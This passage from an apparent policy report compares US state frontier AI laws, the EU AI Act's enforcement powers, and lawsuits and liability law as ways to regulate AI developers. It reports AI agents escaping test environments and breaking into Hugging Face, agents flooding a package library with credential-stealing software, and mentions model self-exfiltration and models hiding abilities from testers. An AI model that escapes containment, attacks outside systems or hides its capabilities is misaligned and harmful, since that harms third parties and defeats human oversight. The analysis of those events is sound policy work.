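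Newsom moved to strengthen the law in September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If most of these incidents resembled the OpenAI case, SB 53 did not require companies to report them.

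Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These measures would go well beyond SB 1047. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

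### Attempts to override state law

California and Illinois limit their cities' power to regulate frontier AI. SB 53 voids any local rule adopted since January 1, 2025, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois made the regulation of frontier models an exclusive state power, so Chicago cannot regulate them, although it can decide how close a food truck may park to a restaurant. New York's act has no such clause, which leaves New York City more room to make its own rules.

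Republicans in Washington have likewise tried to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of them. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to put preemption into that year's defense bill also failed.

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, and put some of those states' federal broadband money at risk. It also called for a proposal for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The White House released its legislative recommendations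 in March 2026, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The order also did little to deter the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois followed the next summer with the support of every Republican who voted in the state House.

These three laws are weak evidence for the usual argument for preemption, which is that companies cannot cope with fifty different sets of rules. That is a fair worry about AI law in general, but these laws share nearly all their definitions, and a company can meet all three states' reporting deadlines by meeting the 72-hour one. OpenAI has endorsed the shared model as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism," according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand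 as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A better argument for preemption is that a few large states end up making rules for people elsewhere who never voted for those states' legislators.

All three laws allow federal rules to replace state requirements. California and New York can let developers follow a federal incident reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its act only if the substitute also requires independent audits. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding any of the three.

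## What the European Union requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, officials can demand access to a frontier model, test it themselves and tell its developer to take it off the market. None of the three American state laws gives anyone those powers. The Act also bans certain manipulative systems and regulates AI in areas such as hiring, but the duties that matter most to frontier developers are in its chapter on general-purpose models.

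Developers have had to follow that chapter since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

### How a model enters the strictest category

The Act puts the most capable models in a category called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American states, belongs there by default. The duties for this category apply regardless of a company's revenue, so a startup with a huge computing budget has the same duties as Google, and the Commission can fine it for ignoring them.

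The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the EU's definition of a systemic risk, which is a risk specific to the abilities of the most capable models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The American definitions of catastrophic risk cover only single large incidents, so a chatbot that harmed thousands of teenagers one at a time could pose a systemic risk in Europe, at least on paper, but not a catastrophic risk in California.

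A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, explains the early deadline. Training takes considerable planning, and companies allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission may therefore hear about a model months before the public does, whereas California's release report is not due until launch day.

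The company can argue in its notice that the model doesn't belong in the category despite its size. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that no company has reported, it can designate the model itself, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The European Commission lists test results, the number of users and access to tools among the criteria for designating models below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new statute. A company that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

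These powers help the Commission catch dangerous models that a fixed threshold would increasingly miss as developers get more capability out of the same amount of computing. A panel of independent scientists helps the Commission look for such models. A simple majority of the panel can send an alert that allows the Commission to investigate or designate a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

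### What developers must do

Article 53 of the Act applies to every general-purpose model, including those far below the threshold. The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. These rules help other businesses and copyright holders more than they protect the public from dangerous models.

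Article 55 sets out the safety duties, which apply only to models with systemic risk (wording reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*). The developer must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

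The duty to mitigate risks is the biggest difference from the American state laws, which mostly require a company to publish a plan and follow it. A European regulator can object that the plan is too weak. But the Act does not define an acceptable level of risk, so an official who thinks a model gives too much help with pathogens has to argue the point with the company's scientists.

### What signing the Code of Practice does

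Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to fill in some of that detail, with input from companies and other groups. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, for models with systemic risk, requires signatories to write a safety framework and report the results of their model evaluations. Testers must try to bring out everything a model can do, since it may hide an ability or not show it in response to ordinary prompts.

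Signing the code is voluntary and does not change a company's legal duties, but it gives the company an accepted way to show that it meets them. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code and that they can expect "increased trust," according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article from the AI law think tank LawAI.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. Meta had not signed any of it as of late July 2026.

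The Commission cannot fine Meta for refusing to sign, but Meta still has to follow the Act. Under Article 55, a company that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that such a company can expect more information requests and has to give more detailed answers. That is a fairly mild incentive to sign for a company with a large legal department, and it becomes strong only if the Commission sends the extra requests and rejects poor answers.

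### Release without approval

A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a frontier model in the EU. It must notify the Commission that the model has crossed the threshold, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer, and no official has to test the model first.

The EU treats most food trucks the same way, apart from any city permit for using the street. So the claim that a food vendor needs permission while an AI company does not is weaker in Europe than in New York, mainly because Europe requires less of vendors. But inspectors hold European vendors to a measurable standard, which the AI Act lacks.

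However, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for investigations, allows the European Commission to order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These can include stopping a company from making a model available.

The Commission can use this power only after finding that the company appears to have broken the Act, so it could not use it against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. Such cases would be rare, because failing to mitigate a systemic risk breaks the Act. A company could also challenge the power itself in the EU's courts, because it comes from a regulation about procedure and the Act provides only for requests to withdraw a model.

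### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. According to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office's first tool is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it may use its formal powers when these aren't sufficient.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information, such as test results or a description of the training data. If the answers are inadequate, or the scientific panel raises an alert, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

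For these evaluations, the Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights, and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing, because a company that could watch the tests could train its next model to pass them. New York's food inspectors arrive unannounced for a similar reason.

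The Commission's evaluators can test how much a model will help with a cyberattack, whereas Illinois's auditors examine only the company's compliance.

If an evaluation gives serious grounds for concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the company reduce the risk. It can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. The company may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these legally binding.

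Lawyers disagree about how much the power to request a withdrawal matters. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. Article 93 contradicts his first claim. He is closer to the truth about the practical effect, because the Commission has no inspector who can seal a model the way one seals a food truck, and the main penalty for refusing a request is a fine. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers.

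The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), lets the Commission fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. The Commission can impose a fine when a company breaks its duties, gives misleading information, denies access to a model or ignores a request to withdraw one.

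For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a 3 percent fine is $300 million. That is 300 times California's maximum for one violation and 100 times the maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. These fines don't go to people harmed by an AI product, who would have to seek compensation under other law, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive.

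A company also has more protection than Anthropic had when the US government shut down its Fable model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings, show the company the documents it relied on and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. This makes the European process slower but more predictable. The Commission can issue an interim order sooner, even before it opens formal proceedings.

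### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the office. That date fits an interview two days later in which Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some accounts give September 1, but that is when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

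Some of the requests were about safety and went to developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how these companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen said some developers did not get a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

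The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many had published little or nothing about their training data, although the Act had for a year required them to publish a summary. This was an ordinary enforcement gap, in which the duty was clear and companies were visibly ignoring it, but nobody had the power to make them comply until August.

A company that ignores the Commission's first request is not fined immediately. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a penalty if it ignores that too.

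In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organizations' computer systems. The Commission is investigating both companies over these incidents, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

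The Commission had not publicly named either company when Euronews published its story. In a speech in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen said only that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. An information request is an early step, and the Commission can send one without opening the formal proceedings that may lead to a fine. It is fair to say the EU is looking into the two companies, but not that it has accused them of breaking the law.

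The Commission has reasons to move carefully. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price," Soares reports. The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act also suggests patience. It began enforcing that law against large online platforms in 2023 and opened cases against several of them, but none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph.

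Campaigners want the AI Office to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that signed an open letter on enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years." She wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models and to look at biological risks without waiting for a visible accident.

### Models in testing or internal use

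Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the models involved in the break-ins. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market. On a narrow reading, this exempts any unreleased model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, takes this view and says the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. On that reading, a company could train the most capable model in the world, use it only internally and have no duties under the Act until it decided to sell it.

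The broad reading relies on how the Act treats internal use. A company that builds its own model into its own product has placed the model on the market. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission's *General FAQ* also treats internal use as covered if it is essential for providing a service to others. A frontier developer that used an unreleased model to write the software behind its chatbot might be covered on that ground. But the passage about systemic risk is in the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but cannot create a duty by itself.

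The research exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that has escaped and is attacking someone else's servers is operating in the real world, whatever its developer intended. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that Tegmark co-founded, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves its controlled environment.

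The Commission has not committed to either reading. It told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty." He thinks the Act will need updating if the exemption turns out to be broad.

The notification rule partly supports the broad reading, because it creates at least one duty that can begin before release. According to LawAI, some commentators go further and argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement has to wait until launch. This argument is much weaker for a model that the company never plans to sell. OpenAI said that the main model in its case was "not intended for public release."

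A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, may make the case easier. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, argues in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that OpenAI has duties for Sol under the Act because Sol is a released product. However, OpenAI released Sol on July 9, after the incident had begun. LawAI still considers Sol the more natural basis for a duty to report, and argues that the report would then have to cover the unreleased model too.

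In that case, an incident involving only internal models would not be covered. The three American state laws are clearer on this point because the risk summaries they require explicitly cover internal use.

### What counts as a serious incident

The duty to report incidents has its own problem because the Act defines a serious incident for AI systems but not for models. Under the Act, a system is a product in use, such as a chatbot, and a model is one component of it. The EU added the chapter on models late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared, and did not adapt the definition.

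An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

On the narrow reading, a company would not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law. LawAI explains that lawyers generally understand "property" here to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

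The Commission reads the rule more broadly. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and give as examples cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration," in which a person or the model itself copies the model's weights out of a secure environment. The last example suggests the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice also requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model led to it, even indirectly. Neither document binds a court, but EU judges consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording, and this rule is meant to alert the AI Office when a systemic risk is materializing.

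The broad reading makes more sense, because a reporting rule for frontier models that excluded most cyberattacks would miss one of the dangers developers are supposed to control under the Code. But companies have to decide what to report before any court has ruled, and a company that would rather not report an incident can cite the definition's wording.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but did not report an incident in May 2026, in which its agents flooded a public library of software packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead the work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). OpenAI did notify the office, so his complaint can be right only if the notice came after the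 post or had not reached him.

Even so, Europe received a formal report about an incident that California said fell below its reporting threshold. It remains unclear whether companies must report near-misses in the EU. LawAI wants the AI Office to confirm that they must when a near-miss shows that a model has become materially more dangerous.

### How many people do the work

The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A few days later, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that about 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's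 AI Office*.

Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than four times the size of the current evaluation unit, although the think tank may be counting some jobs that other teams do now. The Commission has asked for 38 more people for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them joined the unit, it would have 74 people, less than half the number Pour Demain recommends.

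Thirty-six people may be enough for the number of companies, since only a handful train frontier models. That is far more staff per business than city food inspectorates have. But inspecting a food truck takes a few hours and requires modest training, while a serious evaluation of a frontier model can take weeks and requires people whom AI companies will pay far more than the regulator does.

Outside experts could make up some of the shortage, but they must be independent, and the Commission must consider whether they have had a contract with the developer in the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it shrinks an already small pool, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models do so for the companies that make them.

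### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission had proposed the previous November to simplify the EU's digital laws. The package postponed the main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, a category based on how the systems are used. Systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring now have until December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, to comply. AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, which can include machinery and toys, has until August 2, 2028.

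The Omnibus did not change frontier developers' duties or the date when the Commission's enforcement powers began. It also kept August 2, 2026, as the date from which chatbots had to tell users that they are not human, a rule that would apply to the AI girlfriends in Tegmark's story. Companies with older systems got four more months, until December 2, to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. A new ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, also took effect on December 2.

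The changes also made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI products whose maker developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and AI built into the largest online platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. OpenAI already has to assess and reduce the systemic risks of a frontier model, but because of the delay, an employer that uses the same model to reject job applicants will not face the Act's main high-risk rules for another year.

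## Lawsuits, consumer protection and product liability

The strongest reply to the sandwich comparison is that general law already gives AI plenty of rules. In April 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, warned companies that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, uses the same point to argue against new regulators. He thinks product liability, fraud law, civil rights law and the power to recall defective products already cover much of what people fear from AI, so legislators should look for real gaps before writing new rules.

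One clear advantage of general law over a frontier statute is that nobody has to predict the harm. California said OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold in the state's frontier law. But within weeks, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy law.

Four kinds of general law matter most to a frontier developer.

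| Kind of law | Who usually sues | What they must prove | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | People who suffered harm | The developer owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused foreseeable harm | Compensation, plus punitive damages for extreme carelessness |
| Strict product liability | People who suffered harm | The product was defective when it left the developer, and the defect caused the harm | Compensation, even if the developer was careful |
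| Consumer protection | The FTC or a state attorney general | The company misled reasonable consumers, or caused substantial harm that they couldn't avoid and that benefits didn't outweigh | Court orders, civil penalties and sometimes refunds |
| Privacy | Regulators, attorneys general and sometimes users | The company collected or used personal data without the notice or consent the law requires | Fines, deletion of data and sometimes compensation |

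### Negligence and causation

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state attorney general's negligence claim is that OpenAI failed to design ChatGPT safely, test it adequately or warn people of its risks. Internal documents and testimony from former employees can help prove such carelessness, but it is usually harder to prove that it caused a particular death.

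The best-known example is the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT coached him. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A jury could accept everything OpenAI says about Raine's past and still find against it, because a defendant can be liable for making an existing danger worse.

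In lawsuits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues instead that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument is stronger because courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime unless the crime was foreseeable. It could also apply to the worst hazards of frontier models, since a terrorist who used a model to make a pathogen would be committing a crime too.

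Most of the private cases are in California. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including Raine's, under one judge. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without enough testing. Four more plaintiffs sued in the same court on October 14, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the others.

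A separate federal wrongful death suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit or pause it while the state cases proceed, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability would make these cases easier to win, because the plaintiff would not have to show the developer was careless. But it applies only to products, and courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

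The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, in a lawsuit Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let the product liability claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group on Garcia's side, notes that the judge also kept the company's two founders in the case and found the allegations about Google's role sufficient. Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence or an appeals court reviewed the ruling.

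OpenAI is now contesting the same question. In October 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the university shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that some courts ask whether a particular feature, rather than the software as a whole, works like part of an ordinary product, such as a safety mechanism or a warning. A missing age check fits that description fairly well, but a wrong or dangerous answer fits it badly because it resembles the contents of a book, which courts have long treated as ideas, not products. If a model explained how to grow a pathogen, the victims' best claim would probably be about the filter that should have blocked the explanation.

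A company can win such a case and still have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments before trial. Lawsuits are therefore one of the few ways outsiders can get documents that no American frontier law requires developers to publish.

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define them as products and let people sue in federal court over defective ones.

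Plaintiffs can also sue under laws unrelated to products. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements its AI had made, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### The FTC and the state attorneys general

Consumer protection law avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation. The FTC or a state can win by showing that a company's claims were likely to mislead people, without proving who was hurt.

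The FTC's powers are limited. It can order a company to stop a practice, but it can usually seek civil penalties only when a company breaks an earlier order or a specific rule. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended its main way of getting refunds for consumers. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, to answer questions about companion chatbots as part of a study, not a prosecution. Three months later, citing the Trump administration's AI policy, it canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews. The requirements that general law places on AI companies can therefore change with the president, even when the statute stays the same.

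The states have been more aggressive. Florida accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a summary by the privacy group EPIC. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026), Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the suit a likely "playbook" for other plaintiffs. Six weeks later, on October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI.

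The eight states share lawyers and much of the text of their suits (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. They also accuse it of designing ChatGPT to flatter users and make them dependent, much as states had accused Meta before it settled with them in August. Texas filed its own suit nine days later (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

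Most of the alleged harm is to individual users, but the October suits also cite the Hugging Face hack. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If Iowa wins on that claim, a court will have applied general law to a model that OpenAI had not released.

Eight of the ten states now suing OpenAI had signed the August letter about the hack. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told OpenAI in the letter to preserve its records and asked it to stop internal tests of advanced hacking until it could show it ran them safely. The request was understandable after an agent escaped from such a test. But a company that stops testing for hacking ability will know less about what its models can do, and a safety regulator would more likely have asked for a better-isolated test.

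Florida's maximum penalty is $10,000 for each willful violation, far below the $1 million maximum in California's frontier law. But if a court counted each of 100,000 misled subscribers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. Judges have wide discretion over how to count violations and may award much less.

### Florida's attempt to stop OpenAI's development

On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI that would apply while the lawsuit continues. The request covers advertising, but it would also bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and from letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). It would also target the chatbot's use of first-person language and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

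Florida's motion would let OpenAI keep building models if it had independent guardrails, so it is more limited than the headline *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) suggests. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI's leaders have called for restraints and "asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI replied that it wants policies for the whole AI industry, "not just one company."

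OpenAI has a point. An injunction would work much like prior approval, but for a single company, and a county judge would decide which guardrails are adequate. Uthmeier would also have to persuade that judge to control what a California company builds, not just what it sells in Florida. His case for keeping minors off ChatGPT is easier because it concerns a product Floridians already use.

The case has moved slowly, whereas the Commerce Department took Fable off the market in an evening. The case went first to federal court, where a judge sent it back to state court in September for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). In mid-November, seven weeks after the motion, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the case as under deliberation.

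### Privacy law

Florida's suit also relies on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that requires a parent's consent before an online service knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13. Florida says OpenAI knows younger children use ChatGPT, because they can sign up with a false birth date, and that it starts collecting data before a user makes an account. The state argues that breaking the federal law is an unfair practice under Florida's own consumer law, and isn't enforcing the federal law directly.

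Users have also brought privacy claims. In one proposed class action, a mother and her two children are suing over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. In another, two users say that outside contractors review millions of conversations and that the company therefore misled them about privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Regulators enforcing privacy law can require a company to delete its models, which could hurt a frontier developer more than a fine. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had built with them. A similar order might force a frontier developer to discard a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a regulator would need a very good reason to demand it.

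In March 2023, before the EU's AI Act existed, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and an age check. The episode is good evidence for Thierer's view that general law can be powerful, although the regulator's complaint was about personal data, not what the model could do.

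### The EU's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are still arguing about whether it is one. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date.

A victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act might therefore help a victim, though courts have yet to decide which of the Act's duties count. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively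 difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The old directive let countries cap a company's total liability for identical defective items at €70 million or more, but the new one does not. The new directive also makes a developer liable as the maker of a component. If a defective model made another company's toy dangerous, the victim could sue both the developer and the toy company.

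But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in. Free, open-source software is exempt unless a company supplies it commercially. A developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defense. Frontier developers will probably rely on this defense, since researchers often discover what a model can do only after its release.

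The European Commission proposed a companion law to make negligence claims over AI easier, but dropped it in 2025. Negligence claims still depend on each country's rules.

### The same suits against a food truck

Customers can sue a taco vendor for negligence or for selling a defective product, and a state can sue the vendor for lying about ingredients. Vendors face this liability in addition to permits and inspections.

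New York City asks food trucks for proof of workers' compensation and disability cover, but they need other insurance too. New York State requires liability insurance for any vehicle on the road, with a minimum of $25,000 for injuries to one person. Event organizers often also ask food trucks for $1 million of general liability cover. A frontier developer needs workers' compensation cover too, but the frontier AI laws in California and New York don't require it to insure against harm its models cause to the public.

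Lawsuits alone would be a weak way to keep food safe. In a 2001 report for the US Department of Agriculture, Jean Buzby, Paul Frenzen and Barbara Rasco found that plaintiffs won less than a third of 175 jury trials over foodborne illness, and that the median award was about $25,000. Few people who get food poisoning can prove which meal caused it, and a small vendor who poisons a hundred people can't afford to compensate them all.

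The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that the two main reasons to regulate a business in advance, instead of relying on lawsuits, are that victims may never sue successfully and that the business may be unable to pay. Both reasons apply to a taco truck and would also apply to a frontier AI developer whose model helped cause a catastrophe.

### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

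Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard would halve the risk and cost $200 million a year.

The safeguard is a bargain for society because it removes a 1 in 2,000 annual chance of losing $1 trillion, which is worth $500 million a year on average. But the company can lose only the $100 billion it has, so removing the same risk is worth just $50 million a year to the company. If it cares only about liability, it will not buy the safeguard. Making the law stricter doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the company loses every lawsuit.

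Real companies have other reasons to be careful, since their employees would be among the victims of a catastrophe and their customers might be too. If the accident in the example did only $10 billion of damage, the company could pay in full, and the threat of a lawsuit would give it the right incentive. Liability is therefore much better suited to most of the harms in the current lawsuits than to the disasters that frontier laws address.

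The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would award extra damages when a company causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. In the example, the company could never pay for $900 billion of the damage, which averages $900 million a year. If the same carelessness also causes a small accident about once every ten years, an extra $9 billion in damages each time would make up the difference, and the company could afford it.

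This requires a jury to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. It also conflicts with the U.S. Supreme Court's position that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. Legislators would probably have to write a special rule.

### Compulsory insurance

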